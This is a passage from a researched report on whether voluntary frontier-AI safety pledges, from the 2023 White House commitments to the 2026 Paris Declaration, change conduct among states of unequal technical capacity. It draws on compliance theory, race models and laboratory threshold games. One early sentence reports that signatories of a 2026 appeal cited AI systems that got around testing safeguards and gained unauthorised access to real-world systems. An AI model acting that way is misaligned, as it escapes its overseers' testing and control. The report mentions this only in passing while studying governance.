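# Do voluntary frontier-AI safety commitments change conduct among states with unequal technical capacity?

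## What was promised, by whom, and what would count as a change of conduct

Voluntary frontier-AI safety commitments are public promises, or pledges, about the safety of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments usually make them in summit declarations and companies in joint statements, and no court or treaty body can enforce them. Because "frontier AI" means whichever models are the most capable at a given time, a pledge from 2023 covers quite different systems by 2026.

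The signatories differ widely in technical capacity. They include the United States, home to many of the companies that build frontier models, and Sierra Leone, which builds none. It is hard to establish whether signing changed what any of them did, because a signatory may keep a promise it would have kept anyway, or break one that it lacks the means to keep.

### The pledges since 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and governments turned to the safety of such models within months. In 2023 the White House secured voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, and by autumn 2024 the number had grown to 15, according to Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation*. In November 2023 Britain and the United States led a summit at Bletchley Park in England. All 28 governments present, including China's, signed a non-binding declaration on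 closer cooperation over AI risks.

A second summit followed in Seoul in May 2024. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists the leaders of ten states and the European Union. China attended but did not sign. Brookings said the reason was unclear but suggested that Beijing might be wary of a Western-centred scheme. Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* describes a ministers' statement a day later, in which 27 states and the EU aimed for shared risk thresholds. China did not join that statement either. A threshold here is a level of danger, such as a model's ability to help someone acquire chemical or biological weapons.

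Of the promises made at Seoul, the companies' promise to publish safety frameworks is the easiest to check, because it had a deadline. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that sixteen companies undertook to publish one before the next summit, in France. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. The sixteen also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

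More pledges came in the autumn of 2026, including a joint appeal launched by the leaders of Finland and Norway on 21 September. The signatories cited AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is an odd pledge because much of it lists what the signatories want companies to do. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed at launch.

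Eight days later six American technology companies signed an accord at the White House. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon came to the meeting and did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.)

Both states and companies signed the Paris Declaration of 9 November, but governments published different lists of signatories. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states and nine companies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies, with a note that the declaration was still open to endorsements. Neither list includes the United States, although its Treasury secretary took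 part in the meeting, according to a French government communiqué cited in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA objected that the declaration lacks effective enforcement.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that Washington and Beijing, meanwhile, agreed directly with each other in September to set up such a channel. In November, according to the American account, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement.

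| Pledge | Date | Signatories | Absent powers | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments | 2023 | Seven AI companies, later 15 | No state signed | Probe models for risks, watermark AI content, publish transparency reports |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 governments | None of the main AI powers: the US and China both signed | Cooperate more closely on AI risks |
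| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | Ten states and the EU | China | Create or expand safety institutes and cooperate on research |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | 16 companies, with later additions | No state signed; one Chinese company among the first 16 | Publish a safety framework; hold back models with unmanageable risks |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 states and the EU | China | Develop shared thresholds for severe risks |
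| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 21 September 2026 | Leaders from 20 states and the president of the European Commission | US, China, UK, France | Urge mandatory testing before release; explore an international institution |
| US–China safety channel | September 2026 | US and China | All others | Warn each other of serious AI incidents |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September 2026 | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia | Microsoft, Amazon, all non-US companies | Set up internal controls and have insiders and outsiders review them |
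| Paris Declaration | 9 November 2026 | Nine states and nine companies (Dutch list) | US, China; Google, Meta and xAI | Build a common evaluation framework and publish non-sensitive results |
| Trump–Xi understanding | November 2026 | US and China, on the US account | All others | Keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI |

The summits in Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026 had a broader scope than frontier safety. In the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026, the United States and nine partners promised to protect AI supply chains from theft, smuggling and economic coercion (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026), but they made no promises about how anyone should build or test a model.

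### Building, testing and checking

Technical capacity covers three abilities: building frontier models, testing them, and checking what others have built. A state can have one without the others.

Of the technical capacities, building frontier models is the most concentrated. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the sixteen companies that first signed at Seoul. Nine are American, two each are from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and one each is from Canada, France and China. This count overstates the smaller countries' capacity, because a company can sign without having a frontier model. It also understates China's, because most Chinese developers did not sign.

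How far China trails is disputed, and the most vocal parties have a stake in the answer. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in chips. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers could get under licence was the H200, which he described as second-tier, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But chips are only an input, and a lag in chips does not mean an equal lag in models. In the same interview, Bessent said that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, which suggests that China is still competitive. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also give a state that builds no models of its own a capable one to use and study. The Paris signatories acknowledged that users can remove the safeguards from such models.

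Uppsala University (2026) describes three options for a mid-sized economy: adopt foreign systems and depend on the states that control them, limit adoption and risk falling behind, or pool computing power, energy, talent and data with others to build a competitive model. A state that adopts foreign systems may sign a safety pledge about models that another government can withhold from it.

Testing is somewhat more widespread. States usually do it through a safety institute, meaning a government body that tests advanced AI models, whatever its name. Brookings reported that by the autumn of 2024 Britain, the United States, South Korea, Canada, Japan, Singapore and France had set one up, and the EU's AI Office had begun technical cooperation with the American one. The British institute had released Inspect, an open-source platform for evaluating models. Most of the states behind each of the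 autumn 2026 pledges were not on that list. It included only Canada and Singapore among the 20 states behind the Call for Control, and Britain, Canada, France and Japan among the nine in the Dutch list for Paris. Some of the others may have founded an institute since, but having one does not guarantee that a state can test a frontier model competently.

Singapore and the UAE show that a state's ability to test AI doesn't always match its ability to develop it. In 2024 Singapore had an institute and a published testing toolkit, but none of the sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments. The UAE had two of those companies but no institute on the Brookings list.

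However skilled its staff, a safety institute can test a model before release only if the developer gives it access. Around the time of the Bletchley summit, four major developers agreed to give the British institute access to their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet done so, according to a Politico report cited by Computer Weekly.

The scarcest ability is verification, in which someone other than the signatory checks whether the signatory keeps its pledge. For frontier AI, that could require access to another country's models, records or data centres. Governments have so far mostly promised to work towards it. Of the two published versions of the Paris text, the Canadian one lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent, and the Dutch one, dated a day later, adds verification. Even the mechanism for the United States and China to warn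 each other, a more modest step, was not yet operational in mid-November 2026, and the two countries still communicated largely through direct contact between senior officials, according to Reuters reporting relayed by VOA.

### Compliance and effect

A signatory complies when its conduct matches what it promised, whatever the cause. The effect of a pledge is the difference between what the signatory did and what it would have done without the pledge. Compliance is in principle observable, but the effect is only partly so, because nobody can observe what the signatory would have done otherwise.

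A hypothetical example shows how much compliance with a pledge can differ from a change of conduct. Ten companies sign a pledge to have outsiders test their models. A year later eight do so, but six already did before signing. Among ten similar companies that did not sign, the number rises from six to seven over the same year.

Compliance is 80%. The estimated effect is the change among signatories minus the change among non-signatories:

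(8 − 6) − (7 − 6) = 1

Of the eight signatories that complied, six were already doing so at the start, and the conduct of non-signatories suggests that one more would have complied without signing. The commitment therefore appears to have changed the conduct of one signatory in ten.

The subtraction assumes that, without the pledge, the signatories would have gained one complier, as the non-signatories did. Equal starting points make this more believable but don't prove it. The main threat to the assumption is selection, meaning that those who already behave as promised, or plan to, are more likely to sign. Suppose the two companies that changed had hired their outside testers before the pledge was proposed, and signed because it required no further change. The subtraction would still give an effect of one complier, even though the pledge had no effect.

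The comparison can also understate the pledge's effect. If the seventh non-signatory changed because the pledge had led customers to expect what it described, subtracting that change hides part of the effect. The same happens if signatories act shortly before the signing ceremony to have something to announce, because the "before" figure then includes some of what the pledge achieved. The comparison requires equally good information on both groups, and signatories may publish more about themselves. With ten companies in each group, a single case can change the estimate greatly. It would have doubled to two in ten if no non-signatory had changed, and fallen to zero if two had.

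Even this rough comparison is rarely possible for frontier AI. Many of the best-known developers signed at Seoul, which left few similar non-signatories to compare them with. The problem is worse for states, because no group of ten countries resembles the United States or China in everything except having signed.

High compliance may also be weak evidence of changed conduct because the pledge required little. The depth of a pledge is how far signatories must depart from what they would do anyway, so the same wording can be deep for one signatory and shallow for another. In Paris, developers promised mechanisms to shut down their own models. That may take substantial engineering at a company with models running in many places, but a government with no model to shut down would have nothing to do. A deep pledge can also have a respectable effect despite poor compliance. If three of ten signatories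 do what a demanding pledge requires, and none of them would have done so otherwise, compliance is 30% and the effect is three in ten, three times that of the pledge with 80% compliance.

### Why a promise goes unkept

A signatory may break a pledge because it is unwilling or unable to keep it, or because the text is unclear enough that the signatory does not think it is in breach. Anyone who wants better conduct needs to know which reason applies, because a government that lacks the staff cannot comply however much pressure it faces, and training will not persuade one that has changed its mind.

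The Paris signatories promised to publish the non-sensitive findings of evaluations in a standard format. If a signatory has published nothing after a year, outsiders cannot tell whether it had no one capable of running an evaluation, ran one and disliked the result, or classed all its findings as sensitive, which the wording allows.

An observer has to know what a signatory could have done to judge whether it was unwilling or unable to keep a commitment. That judgment takes some technical capacity, and most signatories have little. Few states can therefore contradict a weak state that says it lacked the means. Strong states can cite secrecy instead, and those best able to challenge that excuse may want to use it themselves.

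Loose wording makes it easier for a company to claim that it has complied. In Paris, developers agreed to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already admits no outside evaluators can argue that it complies. At Seoul, companies kept the right to withhold information from the public where disclosure would raise risks or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. Nobody can judge whether a company has used that exception honestly without seeing what it withheld. The companies also said they would share more detail with trusted bodies such as governments, but a government without technical staff could do little with it.

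## What models predict and what laboratory games with unequal players found

Long before the first AI pledges, scholars disagreed about why states break treaties. Because AI pledges, unlike treaties, are not legally binding, some of the scholars' arguments apply to them better than others.

### Help or punishment

The legal scholars Chayes and Chayes (1993) were more optimistic. In *On Compliance*, they assumed that states tend to keep the agreements they join. They admitted that nobody could prove either this or the opposite view, that states break agreements whenever it suits them. It is unclear, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. But they thought their assumption plausible for three reasons. Recalculating costs and benefits takes up officials' time, so ministries usually follow the rule they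 already have. Governments also negotiate terms they can live with. Finally, they feel obliged to obey the law, though this reason applies least well to voluntary pledges.

Chayes and Chayes thought that when states fail to keep a commitment, it is seldom because they decided to cheat. More often the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the capacity to do what it promised, or the change takes longer than expected. Capacity matters more for some promises than for others. Any state, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer, required states to report their consumption of the chemicals that damage it. Four years later only about half had reported fully, and most of the others were developing countries that could not do so without technical help.

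AI pledges contain both kinds of promise: any state can refrain from deploying a dangerous model, but evaluating one takes staff, computers and access.

Ambiguity can also help a technically strong state. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to test parts of a space-based missile defence, and Congress insisted on a strict reading of the treaty that banned testing "components" of such a system. A special unit in the Defense Department checked each test against internal rules and concluded that the devices were too limited to count as components. The rules were secret, and outsiders could not necessarily observe the devices' limits. Chayes and Chayes doubted that Washington would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms. An AI company asks for similar trust when it tests its own model against a danger threshold it set itself.

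If most breaches come from confusion and incapacity, punishment will do little good. Chayes and Chayes therefore favoured technical and financial help, more transparency, and better ways to settle disputes over what commitments mean. Their critics called this approach the managerial school.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states generally complied with their agreements but denied that this showed enforcement was unnecessary. In their analogy, school orchestras whose rehearsals are cut by 75% may still make few mistakes because they have switched to easier pieces, so their low error rate doesn't show that rehearsals don't matter. States likewise choose which agreements to make, and mostly choose ones they expect to keep. A compliance rate is therefore informative only if one also knows the agreement's depth,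 meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

A simple model of a trade agreement shows why depth matters. Two states each have tariffs of 100%. Both would gain by cutting them, but each would gain more for a while if only the other did. A state keeps to the agreement only because the other would otherwise retaliate by raising its tariffs again. In Downs and colleagues' example, an agreement to cut tariffs by 5% holds if retaliation lasts for two periods. Even permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat rises faster with the size of the cut than the benefits of the agreement do. The cheater must lose at least as much from the punishment as it gains by cheating, though the punishment need not be fair or proportionate.

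The historical evidence from Downs and colleagues is less clear. The second round of American–Soviet talks on strategic arms, for instance, led to an agreement that let the total number of nuclear weapons rise by 50–70%, which fits the idea that states comply with shallow agreements. But later treaties cut the two arsenals substantially without any provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues replied that these treaties might be shallower than they look, because the Soviet Union no longer existed to build the weapons the treaties ruled out. That may be right, but their argument depends heavily on what states would have done without a treaty. Nobody can observe that, and it is usually possible to choose an assumption about it that makes an agreement look shallow.

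They were more persuasive about breaches. After the Washington naval treaty of the 1920s, Japan built a battleship 95% heavier than it had announced. Vague wording can hardly explain that difference, and a state able to build such a ship doesn't lack capacity.

The underlying disagreement is about how often the parties to an agreement would gain by cheating. Downs and colleagues conceded that their argument would carry little weight if such situations were rare. For frontier AI, this probably varies by signatory. A state that has promised to test models but employs nobody who can do so fits the managerial account. A developer that could overtake a rival by skipping a month of tests is closer to the tariff example.

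### Agreements that screen their members

An agreement joined only by states that would have complied anyway screens its members without constraining them. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) looked for such screening in Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty. States that accept this article promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions with foreigners.

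The raw comparison makes the treaty look more effective than it was. Between 1967 and 1997, states that had accepted the obligation restricted payments in about 26% of the yearly observations, compared with about 76% for other members. An earlier study by the political scientist Beth Simmons adjusted for measurable differences between the two groups and still found signatories up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments.

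von Stein noticed that much of the change came too early. About four years before signing, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. The Fund encouraged members to sign once they had removed most of their restrictions, so it was in effect picking states that already complied. Some of what set those states apart, such as a government's commitment to open markets, does not appear in any data set. After a statistical correction for such hidden differences, von Stein found signatories 13 points less likely to restrict in the first year after they had lifted their restrictions, and hardly any different after that.

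Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, objected that an agreement can screen and constrain at the same time. A government that expects to sign and fears the embarrassment of an early breach has reason to change its policy before signing, and that change would be partly an effect of the treaty. They also reran von Stein's model without its correction for hidden differences. The first-year estimate was about 14 points without the correction and 10 with it, which suggests that selection explained only part of the gap between her result and Simmons's. The rest came from other choices, such as how to account for the passage of time. When they instead compared signatories with similar non-signatories, they found effects close to Simmons's original estimates.

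The size of the effect is therefore still in dispute, but neither side doubts that selection is a real problem. Under the treaty in question, the Fund could discourage a state from signing before it was ready, and the work of preparing made the signature informative. Most AI pledges have no such gatekeeper, so a signature does not reliably identify those who intend to comply or are able to.

### When keeping a pledge pays

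A simple condition puts the two schools' explanations side by side. A signatory keeps its pledge when

c ≤ p·r + b

Here c is what the signatory loses by keeping the pledge, including any advantage given up to rivals. p is the chance that others will see a breach, and r is what the signatory loses if they do, through penalties, lost contracts or damage to its reputation. b is the benefit it gets because others keep their pledges in return.

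In this notation, the managerial school mostly wants to reduce c by helping signatories that lack money or skill. Transparency raises p. Downs and colleagues would add that a deeper pledge raises c, so p·r has to rise too. An agreement that screens well attracts signatories whose c is already low.

In this example, a leader and a laggard in AI development both have an r of 5. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them for a real signatory.

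| Signatory | c | p | b | p·r + b | Keeps the pledge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader with a comfortable lead | 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 5 | Yes |
| Laggard | 6 | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | No |
| Laggard, better checking | 6 | 0.8 | 1 | 5 | No |
| Laggard, help with costs | 4 | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | No |
| Laggard, checking and help | 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 5 | Yes |
| Leader with a small lead, laggard complies | 5 | 0.8 | 1 | 5 | Yes, only just |
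| Leader with a small lead, laggard does not | 5 | 0.8 | 0 | 4 | No |

The leader keeps the pledge because it can bear the burden of the precautions and outsiders watch it closely. The laggard would give up its chance to catch up by complying, and few people would notice a breach. It keeps the pledge only if it gets both help and better checking.

If the leader's lead shrinks, keeping the pledge lowers its payoff by 5 instead of 2, and it keeps the pledge only while the laggard does too. Helping the laggard therefore also keeps the leader compliant, because without that help the laggard breaks its pledge and the leader, no longer benefiting from reciprocity, then breaks its own.

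These results depend heavily on r. Embarrassment may be the only penalty for breaking a pledge, and some signatories are hard to embarrass. If r were 1 instead of 5, even the leader with the comfortable lead would break its promise, because the right-hand side would be 1.8, less than the cost of 2.

The condition also implies that a signatory can comply with a pledge without the pledge changing its conduct. If the precautions benefit a signatory at least as much as they burden it, c is zero or less, and it takes them with or without a pledge. The pledge can change conduct only where c is positive and no larger than the right-hand side. For a state that cannot do what it promised, c is in effect infinite.

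Chayes and Chayes would object that governments rarely make such calculations, since officials follow a settled rule until something forces them to reconsider. That fairly describes routine business, but a rival's sudden advance is the kind of event that makes officials reconsider, and then the calculation matters again.

### Races between developers

Models of technology races explain why taking precautions puts a competitor at a disadvantage. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model for AI, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus s wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

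A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead of its nearest rival, enmity is 0.5, and each team knows how capable the other is. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the rival could win by choosing a level just below 0.4. That would be worth almost 0.4 to the rival, because it would have nearly a 40% chance of winning without a disaster. Letting the leader win would be worth only 0.3, half of 0.6, so the rival would cut its precautions and win.

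The leader can prevent this by lowering its own safety level to 0.4. The rival would then have to go below 0.2 to win, and its expected payoff from letting the leader win is 0.2, so the rival has nothing to gain. In general, the safest level the leader can hold is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If its lead halves to 0.1, its safety level falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%.

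More teams and more enmity can make a disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. *Racing to the precipice* also finds, less obviously, that the danger rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, which complicates the case for transparency. Inspectors who check whether a developer ran the tests it promised raise p in the condition above. But if their reports also reveal how close the competitors are, they may encourage a rival to take more risks. Ideally, verification would reveal a developer's precautions but not its progress, though a test of what a model can do reveals some of both.

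The model contains no pledges, and it makes racing especially attractive by assuming that there is one winner, that the race happens once, and that a team can always gain speed by giving up safety. As the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *AI race* notes, the same reasoning applies to any technology where the first team gets a disproportionate share of the benefits and can get there sooner by relaxing its precautions. If the second and third developers also do well, or if customers avoid unsafe products, developers gain less from recklessness and pledges are easier to keep.

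*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, applies similar reasoning to states. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes the 2022 model as combining arms-race models, in which states weigh power against the risk of catastrophe, with patent-race models, in which research is uncertain and being first is an advantage. This matters for pledges between governments because a state may fear a rival's lead for security reasons even when there is no money to be made. A defence ministry could therefore see a pledge as accepting inferiority, even if the same pledge would cost a company some sales and nothing more.

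Only one of these race models deals directly with voluntary promises. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, used evolutionary game theory, in which players copy strategies that have worked well for others. In their model, punishing everyone who takes risks can backfire, because it also deters risks worth taking for faster progress. They then let developers choose whether to enter an agreement to act safely, with sanctions for those who entered and broke it. This arrangement led to socially beneficial outcomes in every scenario they considered for a short race.

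Much of the effect of AI pledges in this model comes from sanctions. Developers can stay out of an agreement, but those who join accept punishment if they break it. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), which reviews this line of research, calls the agreements binding. The White House, Seoul and Paris pledges are voluntary both to enter and to keep. The model does support the idea that a pledge developers are free to decline can still change conduct, provided those who join face a penalty for breaking it. The same review acknowledges that the models allow only fully safe or fully unsafe development, whereas a real developer can keep most of a promise and quietly drop the expensive part.

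Experiments with people give some support to the race models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and offered a way to catch up. Their choices depended on what the opponent had just done and on who was ahead. Players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Their general appetite for risk could not explain this alone, but a small set of strategies that respond to the opponent could reproduce the pattern.

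Both findings fit the condition, since reciprocity matters and a laggard gives up more for safety than a leader does. If people take risks because a competitor is ahead, telling them more about the risks may change little. That would weaken a common hope about pledges, that developers will behave once they understand the danger.

Role-playing exercises give a richer picture but weaker evidence. Players act as governments and AI companies and respond to each other as the technology advances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that cooperation was a major challenge. In most games, states raced each other through their companies, and the race led firms to ignore or minimise safety. The report also describes how weak safety measures at one country's leading firms could lead an opposing state to attack militarily. These exercises can reveal possibilities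 that a model with two options leaves out. But the players are responding to a scenario written for them, and they may well expect to race because the game is about an AI race.

### Games in which everyone can lose

In another set of experiments, from research on climate change, everyone loses if the group as a whole does too little, and nobody wins at the others' expense. These games are closer to the summit declarations, which treat severe AI risks as a danger to all countries.

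*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* describes a typical design. The researchers put 240 people into groups of six and gave each person $40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay $0, $2 or $4 into a common account. If the group's total was below a threshold at the end, every player lost 90% of their remaining money. Before the first and sixth rounds, players proposed a group total and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding. Ten groups knew that the threshold was $120. The other thirty each played one of three treatments with an uncertain threshold.

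When everyone knows the threshold, a pledge can be self-enforcing. If all six players give $20, they reach $120 and each keeps $20. If one player gives nothing while the other five give $20 each, the group fails and that player keeps only $4 of the original $40. Each player therefore does better by contributing if the others do. If nobody else gives, a player has no reason to contribute, because one player cannot reach the threshold alone. The group can end up with everyone contributing or no one contributing, and a round of pledges helps it reach the first outcome. This is a much easier problem than the tariff game, where a state gains by cheating even when its partner is honest.

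An uncertain threshold removes most of that advantage. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $240, no single contribution is decisive any more, and each dollar raises the chance of success only slightly. Players who care only about their own expected earnings and take the others' behaviour as given should each give about $2 over the whole game, although the group would do best if each gave about $18. Players can again earn more by cheating, and a non-binding pledge does nothing to stop them.

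Barrett and Dannenberg's *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) reported experiments that support this. Cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the threshold was, even though they could communicate. Uncertainty about the severity of the loss made little difference.

This is discouraging for AI pledges, because nobody knows how much precaution, by how many developers, would prevent a catastrophe. At Seoul, ministers said they would work towards shared thresholds for severe risks. If the findings from the climate games apply to AI, research that narrowed down the danger point could help signatories cooperate even if it did not reduce the danger itself.

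Inequality adds the problem of how much each player should pay. If three of the six players start with $40 and the other three with $20, while the threshold stays at $120, equal payments of $20 no longer work. A poor player who paid that much would keep nothing, but could keep $2 by refusing. If everyone pays two-thirds of what they have, the rich give about $27 each and the poor about $13, and all of them end up better off than if the group had failed. But many other divisions also reach $120, and rich and poor players will prefer different ones, so the group can fail because its members can't agree on a division, even though they all want to succeed.

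Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues tested this in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change in a public goods game* (2011). They also used groups of six, and in some groups half the players began with less money than the others. Inequality made groups less likely to reach the target, while allowing non-binding pledges made success more likely. In the successful groups, rich players tended to signal early that they would contribute a larger share, and the gap between rich and poor narrowed during play.

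Pledges can work among unequal players, at least when the target is fixed and the richer players move first. The AI equivalent might be a leading state that gives others access to its evaluators and test results before asking them to commit. That would reduce c for the states with the least capacity.

*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports an experiment in which poorer players contributed more than richer ones. The paper considered two reasons why unequal groups might share the burden badly. The poor might leave the work to the rich, or they might contribute because a catastrophe would hurt them just as much. A group can avoid disaster when its poorer members do the most, but this arrangement is a poor model for AI, because the states with the least technical capacity have no frontier models to make safer.

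*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected, even when the players came from different cultures. Communication helped people who were already inclined to contribute to carry on after others had fallen behind, but it didn't change the behaviour of committed free riders. The article concludes that climate negotiators may achieve more by building on existing goodwill than by trying to win over sceptics. This may also be true of AI summits, but it is little reassurance if one of the sceptics is a leading developer.

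The experiment closest to current AI diplomacy tested the effect of reviewing pledges. Under the 2015 Paris climate agreement, countries set their own pledges and other countries examine them. *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) compared groups with and without such a review. Review was more likely to affect the group's target and the players' pledges than the amounts they paid. Even where it increased average payments, the effect was relatively small.

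The results on pledge-and-review are mixed. In another laboratory test, it made groups more efficient in every setting tried, possibly because players who would cooperate if others did can use a pledge to find out safely whether their partners are willing. But Barrett and Dannenberg's result suggests that AI summits could mislead observers who measure progress by the text of declarations. If governments review each other's statements and reports, the statements may grow more ambitious from one summit to the next while conduct stays much the same.

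### From students to states

*Cooperation studies of catastrophe avoidance* (Hurlstone, Wang and colleagues, 2016) reviewed these games for lessons for climate negotiators. The games have a major advantage over treaty data because the researchers decide who may make a pledge. The players who pledge are therefore not a self-selected group of cooperative people, and a difference between treatments is good evidence that the pledges caused it.

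That advantage also limits what the games can show. Governments choose whether to sign a pledge, help write it and can withdraw from it, but laboratory games usually omit these choices. An experiment can therefore show that a pledge changes the conduct of people assigned to a game with pledges, but not whether the states whose conduct most needs to change would sign it.

Laboratory games might overstate or understate how much states would cooperate. Players risk far less than governments do, and a student with $40 at stake can be generous, or try something out of curiosity, in a way that a government worried about its security cannot. But unlike strangers in a laboratory, governments deal with each other for decades, can link one issue to another, and employ people to repair damaged relationships.

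A player in a game also decides alone, whereas a state's decision emerges from ministries, legislatures and intelligence agencies that may want different things. Chayes and Chayes thought that large bureaucracies tend to comply out of habit. If so, a game between individuals leaves out one of the main reasons states keep their word. It also leaves out the possibility that a government intends to keep a pledge but cannot get the developers who must carry it out to cooperate.

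The experiments' most serious limitation for AI pledges is the kind of inequality they studied. Players differed in how much money they had or how far they had got in a race, but not in their ability to understand the task. The poorest player in a threshold game knows what a dollar is, can pay it by pressing a key, and can tell whether it has been paid. A government without technical staff can't be as sure what an AI pledge means, how to carry it out, or whether it has been kept.

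## What statistical studies of voluntary norms in other fields found

Researchers who study pledges outside the laboratory have to separate the pledges' effects from the signatories' reasons for joining. The most detailed evidence comes from environmental pledges by American companies. US factories have had to report their toxic chemical releases since 1987, so researchers could compare the pledges with the pollution.

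### The chemical industry's promise

The American chemical industry launched its best-known pledge, Responsible Care, in October 1989. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people five years earlier, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so one careless firm could damage the reputation of all. The main trade association responded by requiring every member to adopt ten principles and more than 100 management practices. Most chemical companies stayed out of the association and so avoided the pledge.

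Responsible Care prescribed procedures but set no limits on pollution. Members promised "ongoing" reductions in waste and chose their own targets. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) pointed out that a company could meet that requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel members but had never expelled one for falling short. AI companies' safety frameworks are similar in that each company writes its own thresholds and mostly reports on itself.

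King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared the total with the amount expected from a plant of that size in the same line of business. Only 130 companies took part in 1990 and 160 by 1996, but these were large and owned about a third of the plants.

The companies that joined already polluted more than their competitors. In von Stein's study of the International Monetary Fund, by contrast, states mostly signed once they already complied. A raw comparison of signatories and non-signatories therefore exaggerates the effect of pledges that attract those with little left to do, and understates the effect of pledges that attract poor performers who need to improve their reputations.

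While in Responsible Care, companies improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was statistically significant when King and Lenox adjusted for measurable factors such as company size and name recognition. When they instead compared each company with its own record, which removes the effect of lasting differences between companies, the estimate was still negative but not statistically distinguishable from zero. Only the few companies that joined or left during the period contribute to that second estimate. The evidence that Responsible Care slowed its members' improvement is therefore weak, but there is no sign in the data that membership helped.

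Members could nevertheless truthfully report progress, because emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade. After 1990 the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 among members. King and Lenox suggested that the programme might have had more effect on non-members, by drawing outside attention to them. If so, comparing the two groups misses part of the programme's effect. Members may also have already made the cheap cuts, which would leave them less room to improve.

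Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to deal with selection more thoroughly. They had explained their doubts about the earlier work, including some about the data, in a draft with almost the same title. King and Lenox had estimated changes in a plant's size partly from the company-reported ratio of one year's production to the previous year's. If a plant's output fell by 20%, the company might enter that ratio as 0.8, 8 or 80.

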